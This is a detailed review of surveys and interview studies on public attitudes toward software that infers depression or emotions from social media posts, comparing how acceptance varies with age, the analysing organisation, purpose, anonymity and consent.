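Only 40 of 176 respondents (22.7%) thought that a recent low mood would be evident from their public social media activity. Of the 44 people who answered a further question, 33 said they post less than usual when their mood is very low, six post the same amount and five post more. This supports the prediction of the man in the 2015 groups that there would be a gap in the data whenever he felt down. The paper does not explain why so few people answered this question.

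Of the same 44 people, 14 (32%) said that what they post when low reflects their true state of mind. The table in Ford and colleagues' paper misprints this as 3%, and both the National Elf Service and The Psychologist repeated the error. The paper's discussion gives the correct percentage but mistakenly describes it as the share whose posts do not reflect their mood.

Cliffe and Dutta conclude that trying to reach undiagnosed people this way could be futile, because so few write about how they feel. Ford and colleagues are more cautious. De Choudhury's 2013 work suggested that posting less could itself be a warning sign, but people go quiet for many reasons, and Ford's team doubts that a drop in activity could predict much.

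The question was also about what would be evident, and software can use signals that a friend would not notice, such as posting at three in the morning or using "I" more often. The survey cannot show whether respondents were right about their own posts, but it does show that many doubted the premise they had to accept when answering the main question.

### Who was more willing

Younger people were generally keener. Among those aged 16 to 24, 85% supported the software and 70% would consent for their own posts. The figures were 65% and 51% among those aged 25 to 34, and 52% and 32% among those aged 35 to 44. Support rose again to 60% at 45 to 54, then fell to 39% at 55 to 64. In every group, fewer people would consent than supported the software, though the gap was only four points in the oldest.

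Ford and colleagues did not test the age differences for statistical significance, and the groups were small. The youngest group had 24 members, so each person accounted for at least four percentage points. In the oldest group, aged 55 to 64, a quarter were comfortable without explicit consent, the highest share of any age group. But that group had only 19 members, so a quarter means four or five people.

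The team tested for differences by gender, ethnicity and past depression and found none significant, but the test could have missed fairly large ones. Consent was 41% among people with past depression and 52.5% among those without. With roughly 100 people in one group and 60 in the other, a gap would need to be about 16 points to be significant. The comparison by ethnicity was even weaker because only 27 respondents were not white.

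So people who have been depressed may be as willing as anyone else, or noticeably less willing. If a quarter of respondents had a history of depression, instead of 62%, and each group answered as it did, overall consent would be about 50%. A younger sample would raise it further. This is only an illustration, because it treats two uncertain percentages as exact, but it is another reason not to conclude that most British users would refuse.

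### Reasons in their own words

In their answers to the questionnaire's open questions, people gave practical reasons for supporting the software. Some thought that a person who occasionally saw an advert for therapy might try it. Others thought the software could help people with mild or moderate depression who do not realise why they are struggling, or introverts who would rather type than talk. One respondent suggested using it for population-level monitoring, broken down by demographic group, to help decide where services should go.

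Other supporters thought companies were already profiling everyone. "Better than what it's currently used for", one wrote. This view is close to the resignation in the 2015 groups, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a supporter is resigned or enthusiastic.

Most respondents who raised concerns wrote about privacy. They expected Facebook to sell the results or hackers to steal them, and thought the information could then affect a person's insurance or credit rating. One person said that social media is a place for self-expression and did not want anyone profiling people there. These fears are about what happens to the label after the charity has placed its advert, which the main question did not mention.

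Some people doubted that the software would be useful. One already saw adverts for online counselling after mentioning a hard time, and sometimes found them intrusive. Another said that friends and family do this analysis unofficially and act on it.

Respondents' doubts about accuracy were reasonable. Several expected software to misread sarcasm or dark humour. One respondent worked with vulnerable young people, and their online activity was full of material about other people's problems. Software would probably wrongly flag this person as depressed, just as an entry in the 2026 eRisk contest confidently flagged people who wrote with empathy about someone else's depression.

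### Has anyone repeated the survey?

Ford and colleagues wrote the questionnaire for this study and recommended repeating it later to see whether opinions were stable. Nobody seems to have done so. By May 2026 the journal listed about 30 works citing the study, and none had a title that suggested a replication.

The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the United States and covers only support in principle. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2019) reports a June 2019 survey of 2,132 adults from a national panel. It asked whether it was acceptable for a social media company to monitor users' posts for signs of depression, so that it could identify people at risk of self-harm and connect them to counselling. Of the respondents, 27% found this acceptable, 45% found it unacceptable, and 27% were not sure.

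Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2021), in *Ctrl-Shift*, put the same question, word for word, to 1,138 Americans in 2020 and another 1,537 in 2021. Adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics, the odds of accepting the practice were 2.2 times as high in 2020 and twice as high in 2021, compared with 2019. Odds are the share who accept divided by the share who don't, so doubling the odds from Pew's 27% gives acceptance of a little over 40%.

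Goetzen and colleagues think the pandemic may have made people more willing to share data for health purposes. But the 2019 answers came from Pew's panel, which recruits by post, and the later ones from a commercial panel that recruits partly through online adverts and frequent-flyer schemes. Acceptance of government data collection to find terrorists fell over the same period, so the second panel was not simply more approving of everything. Still, people who join a panel through an online advert may be more relaxed than others about a company reading posts, and the study cannot rule that out.

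The American results by age give some support to the British pattern. In 2019, the odds of accepting the practice were about half as high among Americans aged 30 to 49 as among adults under 30, and less than a third as high among people over 50. A year later, those aged 30 to 49 were as accepting as the youngest group, but older people were still less accepting.

*The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think* reports a smaller survey on suicide and self-harm. Of 43 young people, 67% agreed that companies should use AI to identify users who show signs of risk, and 74% agreed that companies should use it to send those users help and resources. Yet 37% agreed that companies should not use AI to detect risk and intervene in any way because doing so is unethical. The 67% and 37% correspond to 29 and 16 people, so at least two of the 43 agreed with both statements. The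 group is too small to prove much, but the overlap suggests that answers can depend a lot on which statement people read.

None of these later surveys asked whether respondents would allow the analysis of their own posts, so they cannot confirm or correct the 44%.

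## How do people feel about software that infers emotions from posts?

Emotion recognition has many uses besides detecting depression. Companies use it to learn how people react to brands, adverts and games, usually without telling them. Most people who have been asked about emotion recognition in general dislike it, but few of the questions were about written posts and even fewer were about health.

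### A national survey about brands and faces

McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, reports a British survey from November 2015. The polling company ICM Unlimited asked 2,068 people five questions online about emotion recognition and weighted the sample by region, age, gender and social class. On average across the five questions, 50.6% were "not OK" with it, 30.7% accepted it if the information was anonymous, 8.3% accepted it even if companies linked the information to other personal data, and 10.4% did not know.

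Only one of the five questions was about social media, so the 50.6% does not measure opinion on analysing posts. The others were about billboards that scan onlookers' faces, games that track players' heart rates, films that change with the viewer's expression, and voice search that responds to mood. McStay gives no separate figures for social media but notes that answers varied little between the five technologies. McStay's earlier article in LSE Business Review, *Tech firms want to detect your emotions and expressions* (2017), also presents the averages as views on "any form of emotion capture technology".

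The social media question also had little to do with mental health. Respondents read that companies analyse the images people post, looking for brand logos and facial expressions, to find out who uses their brands and what emotions those people display. The question did not mention written posts or health. Someone could object to a drinks company studying their holiday photos and still welcome a health service estimating depression in their county.

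The answers do bear on whether people would consent to the use of their own data, because respondents chose between first-person statements such as "I am not OK with my data being collected in this way". In total, 39% accepted emotion recognition in some form. That is close to the 44% in Ford and colleagues' survey who would let software look for depression in their own Facebook content, but the purposes, wording and samples differed so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

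Age made a large difference, while gender, social class and region made little.

| Age | Not OK | OK if anonymous | OK even if linked to them | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 31.4% | 43.1% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| 25–34 | 38.7% | 35.5% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| 35–44 | 48.6% | 29.0% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| 45–54 | 48.1% | 32.3% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| 55–64 | 62.0% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 65 and over | 66.3% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 8.0% |

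The youngest group was the only one in which a majority (57%) accepted some form of emotion recognition, and only one in seven of that group would let companies link the result to them. McStay suggests that opposition will fade in future decades, but a single survey can't show that, because young people may become warier as they age.

### Would anonymity be enough?

McStay was mainly interested in emotion recognition that does not identify people. European data protection law covers information that can single a person out, so a shop that reads its customers' moods without keeping names may fall outside it. Half of the respondents rejected emotion recognition even though they could choose an answer that included anonymity.

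McStay argues that privacy here is a matter of dignity, which a company can violate without knowing anyone's name. Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International told McStay that a system that uses no personal data "is still taking something from me". His objection resembles the unease of the woman in the 2015 focus groups who disliked being listened to at all.

Another possibility is that respondents didn't believe the promise, just as many people in the Swiss focus groups doubted that anonymisation works. The survey results fit either explanation, but the difference matters for population-level monitoring. An independent audit might reassure people who distrust the promise, but it wouldn't reassure people who don't want software guessing at their feelings at all.

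### A later survey that is easy to misread

In the summer of 2022, ICM ran another British survey on emotional AI for McStay's research group. It also happened to have 2,068 respondents, so the two are easy to confuse. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 19% were comfortable with the survey's social media item and 59% were uncomfortable. Because the survey's introduction mentioned "computer analysis of social media posts" as one way to measure emotions, the result could be misread as showing that 59% of British adults object to such analysis.

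Respondents to the item said whether they would be comfortable with people using "digital manipulation tools" to promote political and social causes. These tools were deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people, and bots, which are programs that pose as human users and amplify messages. They were described as able to deliver "emotionally powerful but false messages". The answers don't show how people feel about software that reads posts for signs of depression.

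The rest of the survey doesn't ask about monitoring posts for mental health. *Emotional AI Survey, UK* (McStay, Bakir and colleagues, 2023), the published dataset, lists 38 questions on ten uses of the technology: deepfakes and bots, elderly care homes, policing, private security, schools, employment, cars, home robots, political campaigning and children's toys. The same group's 2020 survey asked about political advertising on social media and also found discomfort, according to Technology and Society's *Hello Automated Empathy*, but that is not mental health monitoring either.

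The toy question shows how much people's answers can depend on which part of a practice they are considering. Only 34% were uncomfortable with a toy that responds to a child's emotions for fun, and 38% were comfortable, but 68% were concerned about where the data would go and who could use it.

The focus groups that Bakir and colleagues held beforehand, in 2021, are more relevant. They took 46 people, in ten groups, through a story in which Facebook profiles a user's emotions and chooses what to show them. Some liked the result. One thought it relevant and "not really intrusive", and another appreciated better-targeted adverts. But in every type of group, some people disliked having their emotions profiled even when it made the content more useful. "It's a human emotion. We own it," said Theo, a participant who knew the technology from a previous job.

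### Why emotions seem different from other data

Theo's remark is similar to what Americans said in interviews for Andalibi and Buss's *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020). The researchers interviewed 13 social media users, mostly for well over an hour. All had posted about both good and bad experiences in the previous year, such as a new job or the end of a relationship. The researchers asked them to imagine that the platform had used software to infer how they felt.

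Participants saw emotions as a special kind of data for several reasons. They thought emotions drive behaviour, so anyone who knows how a person feels could influence what that person does. They also found emotions more intimate than other information, and one compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Unlike a therapist's patient, who chooses whom to tell, participants had no say in what the software inferred or who saw it.

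They also thought emotions were too complicated for a computer to read. One said that feelings are hard to define "even for the person feeling it". But some were afraid that software could read them very well. A 58-year-old woman found it frightening that people are "so easily read".

Most of the 13 participants reacted badly to emotion recognition, calling it invasive or scary, though four were not entirely uncomfortable with it. One of them, a 52-year-old woman, said it didn't really bother her because she never posted anything radical. But she also said she would be upset to find out that a platform had done it without telling her, and compared it to having cameras in the house. A survey would have recorded her as comfortable or uncomfortable depending on which thought the question prompted.

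Some people were more troubled by software that predicted their future feelings than by software that detected their present ones. One woman would have accepted detection but not prediction, and another asked what right anyone had to tell her how she would feel tomorrow. This matters for mental health monitoring because the most useful warnings come early, and warning of a coming episode of depression requires the kind of prediction these participants found hardest to accept.

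The 13 participants were not typical users. The researchers recruited them through their own social media accounts and Craigslist adverts in Detroit and Houston, and already knew three of them. Nine were women and only one was a man. All 13 had chosen to write about emotional events online, so they had more at stake than people who don't. The researchers also didn't specify what the software would be used for, so participants could imagine the uses they feared.

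### The harms people expected

Many of those fears were about manipulation. Participants imagined companies using people's low moods to sell things, and one gave the example of adverts for expensive products aimed at people who feel vulnerable. Another participant thought that people less privileged than themselves would suffer more, for example through higher insurance premiums.

The 58-year-old woman, who had depression, raised the fear most closely related to mental health. She thought Facebook's choice of content already harmed her emotional health at times. If software recognised that she was depressed, she expected it to notice that she was drawn to gloomy articles and show her more of them. In this scenario, an accurate inference would make her illness worse, because the platform would use it to keep her attention.

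A well-meant response could also do harm. One woman described someone who had a bad time a year ago and has since recovered. An advert about overcoming heroin addiction could put that person back in their earlier state of mind. The 2018 plan to show charity adverts to depressed Facebook users would carry the same risk if the software relied on old posts.

Others worried about the record the software would leave. A 27-year-old participant imagined people in the year 2200 believing a machine's guess about feelings the participant had never expressed. Another said that if an algorithm gave them bad advice, they alone would be accountable for the result.

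Participants also named a wider, political danger. One, a woman with depression, feared that companies able to understand and manipulate feelings could help a totalitarian government take hold, or provoke unrest. Andalibi and Buss connect this fear to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was recent when they did their research. The danger does not depend on what happens to any one person's data, so someone might refuse analysis even if the software never revealed anything about them.

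### Posting less, or more vaguely

Many participants expected to change what they did online if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions. A 22-year-old man said he would probably delete his account. A 25-year-old woman would ask everyone she loved for their phone numbers and text them instead. A 52-year-old woman liked Facebook too much to leave. Others would stay but write more vaguely, and one expected to find it hard not to think about the algorithm when posting, or not to try to game it.

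Andalibi and Buss treat these statements as evidence of what people value and do not predict that people would act on them. If even some did, the effect on monitoring could be serious. People with depression may already post less when they are low, and the data would then also be missing the people who most dislike being analysed. This second gap would probably appear when the platform announced the practice, so an analyst might mistake a change in posting habits for a change in the nation's mood.

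Study participants have repeatedly asked for honest notice, but if the operator gives it, the measure could become worse. Keeping the practice quiet would protect the data only until someone revealed it. Users also stand to lose, since Andalibi and Buss point out that some people, especially those from marginalised groups, rely on social media for support they may not find elsewhere.

### When the software is right

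Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed social media users for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* and found that many were uncomfortable with highly accurate emotion inferences, although developers usually treat inaccuracy as the problem to solve. Some thought that accurate inferences would threaten their agency and their ability to grow as people.

Wrong and correct inferences cause different kinds of harm. A false positive labels someone with an illness they don't have, while a correct inference takes away a person's choice of whether and when to tell others, and may reveal something they haven't yet admitted to themselves. More accurate software would wrongly flag fewer people, but it would also identify more people who do have a disorder, some of whom may have told nobody.

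This complicates the 2018 British result. Ford and colleagues asked people to suppose that the technique worked well, which removes the objection that it is inaccurate but may strengthen the objection that it is intrusive. Some of the people who refused might have been more comfortable with software that could not reliably tell how they felt.

Participants in Grill and Andalibi's study wanted platforms to preserve privacy and ambiguity. A post can be half a joke, or mean one thing to a close friend and another to a colleague. Software that assigns it a single emotion removes ambiguity that the writer may have intended.

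The researchers studied folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of technology they cannot inspect. Some participants reasoned that emotion recognition must be accurate simply because it is AI. Others doubted that software could detect inner feelings at all, since people perform emotions for an audience and express them differently in different situations.

People who assume that AI is accurate may accept a false label. Grill and Andalibi cite earlier research in which some people doubted their own view of their personality after an algorithm disagreed with it. People who assume that software can't read feelings may agree to analysis because they expect nothing to come of it. Kelley and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption was close to the truth for depression and Twitter posts in 2022, but people who consent for that reason have not agreed to analysis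 by later software that works.

Participants also found platforms' current explanations inadequate. They wanted to understand the system as a whole and what companies do with the results. Some thought this would let them be more thoughtful about what they did online, and some wanted to check and dispute claims of accuracy. Users could dispute a label only if the platform told them it had classed them as sad or depressed. In the 2015 focus groups, a woman who liked the idea of flu tracking thought such a message would make her feel worse.

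### Eleven settings, and the newest surveys

Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber then surveyed a larger sample of nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in 11 settings, including health care, social media, education, cars and border control. University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports that comfort was low in all 11 settings, though highest in health care, and that unease was particularly common about its use in social media, job interviews and consumer research. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness and surprise than other emotions.

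Analysing posts for mental health combines the setting people liked best, health care, with one they liked least, social media. The survey treated these as separate settings, so its results don't show which would matter more to someone whose doctor or health service wanted to read their posts. The university's account also gives no scores, so the gap between the two is unknown. The preference for detecting happiness offers little support for mental health monitoring, which mostly looks for sadness and fear.

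Disabled people were significantly less comfortable than others. This is a warning for mental health projects, because their software is meant to find people with long-term mental illnesses, which can be disabilities. The account of race is contradictory. Minorities are first listed among the less comfortable groups, but people of colour are then reported to be generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. The first statement may refer to other minorities, but this isn't explained. In the British focus groups, two of which consisted of disabled people and two of people from ethnic minorities, concerns about manipulation differed little between groups, though a difference could easily have been missed with 46 participants.

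None of these surveys separates dislike of the inference from dislike of not being asked for consent. Roemmich and Andalibi have designed one that comes closer. They describe situations at work and in health care to a representative sample of 300 Americans and to a second sample that includes people from marginalised groups. The descriptions vary the type of data and cover 14 purposes, but always assume confidentiality and consent. Any discomfort is therefore more likely to come from the inference or its purpose. The design does not cover platforms that analyse posts.

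In the most recent survey, *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) questioned 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that act on social cues. Participants supported the existence of such agents for other people far more than they wanted to use one themselves. Ford and colleagues found a similar gap between support in principle and people's consent to the use of their own data, but declining to use a chatbot is easier than keeping software away from one's posts.

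## Does it matter who analyses the posts and for what purpose?

In most surveys about depression and social media, the analyst is a company, usually Facebook. People give different answers when the analyst is a therapist, a university, a government department or an employer. The purpose also matters, though probably less than people think.

### A therapist who is worried

In the 2015 focus groups, most people with a history of depression liked the idea of a psychiatrist following their posts with their permission. Rieger, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked more patients a similar question in *Psychiatry Outpatients’ Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data*. Research assistants offered a questionnaire to everyone except young children in the waiting room of a university psychiatric clinic in the north-eastern United States, and 238 patients returned it. Of the 133 who had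 a social media account and were in talk therapy, 99 (74.4%) said they would share their posts with their therapist if the therapist was concerned about how they were doing.

This is much higher than the 44% in Ford and colleagues' survey who would let software look for depression in their own Facebook content, but the patients were agreeing to much less. They would show posts to someone who already knew about their illness, when that person was worried, and the question did not mention software. Rieger and colleagues presume that fewer patients would share everything all the time, which continuous monitoring would need.

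Many of the 99 also set limits. Of the 94 who said what they would share, 50 would share both public and private posts, 25 would pick posts from both, and 19 would share only their public posts, which strangers can already see. Overall, 74% of patients were willing to share posts with the therapist, but 56% would include anything private and 38% would share everything. Patients who pick can leave out the posts that would worry the therapist most, but some may agree only because they can pick.

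The therapist might not have learned much from the posts anyway. Only 26% of the patients with an account said they posted about their mood or feelings, while 76% posted photos.

Rieger's team also asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was in the news at the time. Among patients with a social media account who were in talk therapy, 23% said it had made them more hesitant to share their social media with their therapist. Among patients with a working smartphone, 30% were more hesitant to let university researchers collect data from it. Neither the therapists nor the university had any part in the scandal, so one company's conduct can make people more hesitant to share data with others. However, the questionnaire named the scandal, which some patients might not have thought of themselves, and patients who were more hesitant would not necessarily refuse.

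The team asked patients about 14 kinds of phone data that an app could record automatically. Between 41% and 61% were willing to share each kind with researchers, and 67% were willing to share the same data with their therapist. Some of the remaining third may have been unwilling to share data with anyone, while others may have preferred a researcher they would never meet to a therapist who could bring up the data at the next appointment.

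### When software does the reading

*Patient Willingness to Consent to Mobile Phone Data Collection* (Di Matteo, Fine and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 82 patients at a Toronto clinic for mood and anxiety disorders about a hypothetical phone app that would help their doctor diagnose and treat them. In general, 41% said they would install the app, and another 43% said they might if they knew more.

Patients were less willing when asked about the data the app would collect. While 46% would let it record when their screen was on, 35% would let it track their location. Only 20% would let software search their text messages for words such as "tired" or "depressed", and 53% refused, even though the app had a medical purpose and would pass on only the words it found. Text messages are more private than most posts, so the 20% probably underestimates willingness to have posts analysed, but this was the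 only question about software reading what patients write.

### Health records are not posts

Kirkham, Lawrie and colleagues (2022), in *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing*, found a much higher figure in Britain. They surveyed 2,187 people who had used the National Health Service (NHS), and 89.7% would share their mental health data for research. This does not show support for analysing posts, because the survey concerned data that health services routinely collect, such as patients' electronic records, and not anything people had written online.

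Medical records and social media posts differ in ways that matter to consent. A medical record describes someone who has sought care, while software that analyses posts makes new guesses about people who may never have told a doctor anything. In the 2025 survey of young people, respondents considered their social media data the more personal of the two. Kirkham's team also recruited through posters, social media and a science festival, which probably attracted people who like research.

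The survey is more useful for showing who was willing. People who were more satisfied with the NHS were more likely to share, so answers partly reflected opinions of the organisation holding the data. After allowing for satisfaction, people who had experienced mental illness were slightly more willing than people who had not. But 54 respondents preferred not to say whether they had ever had a mental illness, and their odds of giving a higher willingness rating were about a quarter of those of people with no such history. This group is small, but software that analyses posts might infer what they chose not to disclose.

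People are also divided about what emotion AI would do in health care. Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, analysed written answers from 395 American adults and found a corresponding fear for nearly every hope. Some participants expected better diagnoses, while others expected inaccurate and biased ones. Some thought the software would help patients disclose things they find hard to say, and others thought it would replace the patient's own account. Participants also hoped it might identify people at risk of self-harm and feared it might wrongly label people as dangerous. The questions were about emotion AI in general, so the answers don't show whether people would feel differently about the analysis of social media posts.

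### Universities, governments and companies

The largest body of opinion research is about researchers' use of posts. Little of it concerns mental health, but it covers choices any monitoring project would face, such as whether to ask permission and whether to keep names.

Golder, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, reviewed 12 studies of social media users and five of researchers, with more than 5,400 participants in total. Opinions ranged from calling such research essential to saying it should not happen, and three studies that measured people's general reaction got very different results.

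In one study, American researchers interviewed 132 students aged 18 and 19 about their health, then told the students that they had found them through their public Facebook profiles. 56% liked the idea or were fine with it, 29% were neutral or had no particular comment, and 15% were uneasy or concerned. In a second study, 37% of users were not at all concerned about university researchers using their social media information, and 46% were slightly concerned. In a third, 60% of British adults said that individuals' data should not be shared with third parties for research.

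Golder and colleagues point out that the third study named the government and companies as examples of third parties, while the first two asked about universities. They also suggest that the students were more positive because they were young. Speaking directly to the researchers who had looked them up may have made the students more polite.

The second of these surveys supports the explanation about who receives the data, because the same people judged three kinds of analyst. Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2017), in *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research*, report that 16% were quite or very concerned about universities using their tweets for research, compared with 49% for government and 51% for commercial research. The team recruited the roughly 365 respondents through social networks, and their average age was 25, so the percentages don't describe the British public. The gap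 is still large, although people who volunteer for a university's survey probably trust universities more than most.

Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had about twice the odds of greater concern about government and commercial use compared with heterosexual respondents, but the groups did not differ significantly on university research. People who have more to lose from exposure may therefore object to who analyses their posts rather than to the analysis itself.

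For population-level monitoring, it matters which part of government analyses the posts, because people may trust a ministry, a police force and a public health agency very differently. Survey questions about "the government" do not distinguish between them. The 49% who were concerned about government research and the 89.7% who would share NHS data come from different samples and concern different data, but they suggest that a health service would be better placed to do the monitoring than a government department without a medical role.

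### Does the purpose matter as much as people say?

When people discuss the subject at length, they talk about purpose. For *Research Using Social Media* (2014), the National Centre for Social Research, a British research institute, held four focus groups and four interviews with 34 people. Some participants accepted the research, some doubted its methods, and others had no strong feelings because they thought it would happen whatever they said. Williams and colleagues, describing the same discussions, say that few participants worried about who employed the researcher but many worried about the purpose. They did not want their posts used to "drive an agenda" they would have rejected, and were more relaxed about research that might improve public services.

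For *#SocialEthics*, Evans, Ginnis and Bartlett (2015) asked 1,250 British adults which uses of social media data should not happen. They described the recipients as "third parties, such as the government or companies" throughout, but varied the purpose and whether the data were about individuals.

| What the site shares with third parties | Should not happen, if for research | Should not happen, if for marketing |
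|---|---|---|
| Individuals' data | 60% | 65% |
| Overall numbers not linked to individuals | 32% | 33% |

Objections fell by at most five percentage points when the purpose was research instead of marketing, but almost halved when the analysis used overall numbers instead of individuals' data. This agrees with the 2015 focus groups, which made aggregated results a condition, and comes from a larger sample. About a third of the public still objected to the use of overall numbers.

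When people in focus groups talk about purpose, they may be talking about the analyst. They expect companies to seek profit and universities to seek knowledge, so they infer the purpose from the organisation. When Evans and colleagues kept the recipients the same, the word "research" did little to make people comfortable with giving data to the government or companies.

The same team also asked respondents how likely they would be to approve imaginary research projects, from 1 (definitely not) to 10 (definitely). The projects differed in features such as who they were for, their purpose, how anonymous the data were, and whether the posts were already public. Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey, reports an average score of 5.02, slightly below the middle of the scale, and 41% of respondents averaged 4 or less. Approval depended most on whether the posts were already public, how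 anonymous the data were, and who had commissioned the project. The project's purpose and the subject of the posts mattered less.

Some people object to monitoring individuals even for a medical purpose. In *Public Concern About Monitoring Twitter Users and Their Conversations*, 603 Americans considered a plan to monitor Twitter for people who might join clinical trials. Nearly half agreed that social media monitoring is a form of eavesdropping that invades their privacy, and more than a third disagreed.

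### Being told, being asked and being quoted

Awareness was low in most of these studies. In the British survey by Evans and colleagues, 38% thought that sites' terms allowed the sharing of individuals' data for research, while 57% knew that sites used data to choose adverts. Only 31% objected to the use of data for adverts. People may have become used to the practices they know about, or they may assume that a practice they dislike can't be allowed.

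Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found a similar lack of awareness among 268 Twitter users with an average age of 32. According to Fiesler's university (CU Boulder, 2018), most may not have known that researchers use tweets at all. According to Proferes's university, the University of Kentucky, most thought researchers should ask permission and wrongly believed that failing to ask broke Twitter's rules. Researchers occasionally study deleted tweets too, and the woman in the 2015 focus groups who relied on deleting things she regretted would presumably have objected.

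Many people know a platform's terms but don't accept them as implied consent to research. In Williams and colleagues' survey, 76% knew that by accepting Twitter's terms they had agreed to let third parties access some of their information. Yet almost 80% expected researchers to ask before publishing their tweets, and over 90% wanted to be anonymous in anything published. Respondents who knew about the terms were somewhat less likely to expect to be asked.

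These last two figures are about publishing tweets, not counting them. One participant in a study that Golder and colleagues reviewed wrote a public blog about living with diabetes and wanted people to read it, but said that finding it quoted in a medical paper without permission would feel like theft. Removing the name might not help, because anyone can find the author by searching for the quotation online. Paraphrasing makes the author harder to find, but some users worry that researchers will distort what they meant. A project that publishes only weekly totals avoids these problems, unless the researchers illustrate their method with real posts.

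Consent also depends on what people expected when they posted. Some participants in the 2014 discussions thought researchers could use posts on professional networking sites without asking, because people write them for a wide audience and put less of their private lives in them. Participants wanted more care with photographs, which often show people who did not post them, and with sensitive subjects, which would probably include depression.

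In *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021) surveyed American Facebook users, who rated descriptions of research projects. The type of researcher, the content, the purpose and whether people knew about the data collection influenced their comfort. Since reactions to one site might not apply to another, the same researchers then compared platforms in *When research is the context*.

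### Platforms and insurers

People seem to object less when a platform doesn't share their data. In the survey by Evans and colleagues, 33% objected to sites using data to personalise what users see, about half the share who objected to sites passing individuals' data to others. These were everyday uses, though, which are very different from tailoring a feed to someone's diagnosis. In Pew's 2019 survey, more Americans rejected than accepted a platform looking for signs of depression.

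Insurers come up in this research mainly because people fear they will get the results later, as in the Swiss focus groups and the 2018 British survey. A person could therefore trust the first analyst completely and still refuse to have their posts analysed, if nothing prevents that analyst from selling or losing the data.

### Doctors and employers in the same experiment

Polls rarely change one feature at a time, so it is hard to separate the effect of who analyses the data from the effect of why. Roemmich and Andalibi came closer to doing this in their survey on emotion AI at work and in health care, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Each participant rated 56 combinations of analyst, purpose and type of data on a scale from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). Participants were told to assume that the analyst would store the results for as long as the law allowed.

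In the representative sample, average comfort was 32.5 for employers and 49.7 for health care providers. The averages were almost identical in the second sample, which had 385 people from marginalised groups, including people with experience of mental illness. Participants were clearly more comfortable with health care providers than with employers, but even with consent and confidentiality guaranteed, average comfort with providers only reached the middle of the scale.

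The table shows how much some of the purposes changed comfort in the representative sample, compared with the vaguer purpose of giving the employer or provider insights into people's wellbeing.

| Purpose | Employer | Health care provider |
|---|---|---|
| Infer whether people may harm others | +6.4 | −0.3 (could be zero) |
| Infer whether people may harm themselves | +3.2 | −0.3 (could be zero) |
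| Share the results with academic researchers | +4.2 | −2.6 |
| Infer mental health for a group only | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Infer each person's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Diagnose mental illness earlier | −1.3 (could be zero) | −2.0 |
| Diagnose neurological disorders earlier | +0.6 (could be zero) | +2.2 |
| Develop a program that conducts therapy | +1.7 (could be zero) | −7.9 |

The analyst mattered more than the purpose, as in the British surveys. The most and least accepted of the 14 purposes were about 10 points apart for each analyst, while the two analysts were 17 points apart on average.

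When the purpose was to share results with academic researchers, participants found analysis by employers more acceptable but analysis by health care providers less acceptable. They may have seen sharing as a sign that an employer had a respectable motive, but as a breach of confidentiality by a health care provider.

Reporting results only for groups made a difference of about six points for employers, who could otherwise use a result against a particular worker. For health care providers the difference was about one point, which could be due to chance. People may want group results mostly when they don't trust the analyst with their name. If so, a health service would gain less from reporting only totals than a company or a ministry would.

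Participants did not find the analysis more acceptable when its purpose was earlier diagnosis of mental illness, the purpose closest to individual-level detection. They were about four points more comfortable with health care providers using the software to look for neurological disorders, such as dementia or ADHD, than for mental illness. Stigma could explain the difference, but the scores are not enough to confirm it.

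Trust had a bigger effect than any purpose. Comfort was 0.44 points higher for every extra point of trust (on a scale from 0 to 100) in how health care providers handle sensitive information. Two people 40 points apart in trust would differ by about 18 points in comfort, as much as the average gap between employers and health care providers. Participants rated their trust after responding to the situations, so some may have adjusted it to match their earlier answers.

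The averages are a better guide to what participants felt than the paper's charts of predicted comfort, which seem to contradict them. The charts put health care providers below employers, and Roemmich and Andalibi interpret this as greater sensitivity about emotional privacy in health care. But the model's starting point is a person who rates their trust in the analyst at zero and does not consider emotional information sensitive at all, and few people are like that.

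Participants were also slightly more comfortable with analysis of speech and text than of faces, by 2.7 points for employers and 4.1 for health care providers. This is mildly encouraging for analysis of posts, but the speech and text came from people's daily activities and device use, and participants didn't rate posts separately. The descriptions of purposes often implied a benefit, which probably raised the scores.

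In interviews for Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi's *Emotion AI at Work*, 15 American workers described employers' use of emotion AI as a deep violation of their privacy. An employer also has less need than a doctor for an app or a medical record, since many workers' posts are public and a manager can look them up.

### Conditions that change acceptance

The table lists the conditions that studies have compared directly, or for which they have at least measured people's reactions. Most of the evidence concerns research or emotion AI in general, so the direction of each effect is more likely than its size to apply to mental health monitoring.

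| Condition | Acceptance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A university does the research, not government or a company | Rises strongly | 16% quite or very concerned, against 49% and 51% (Williams and colleagues) |
| A health care provider does the analysis, not an employer | Rises strongly | Comfort of 49.7 against 32.5 (Roemmich and Andalibi) |
| Third parties receive only overall numbers | Rises strongly | 32% object, against 60% for individuals' data (Evans and colleagues) |
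| The posts are already public | Rises | The largest influence on approval of research projects (Golder and colleagues) |
| The purpose is research, not marketing, with the same recipients | Rises slightly | Objections fall by one to five points (Evans and colleagues) |
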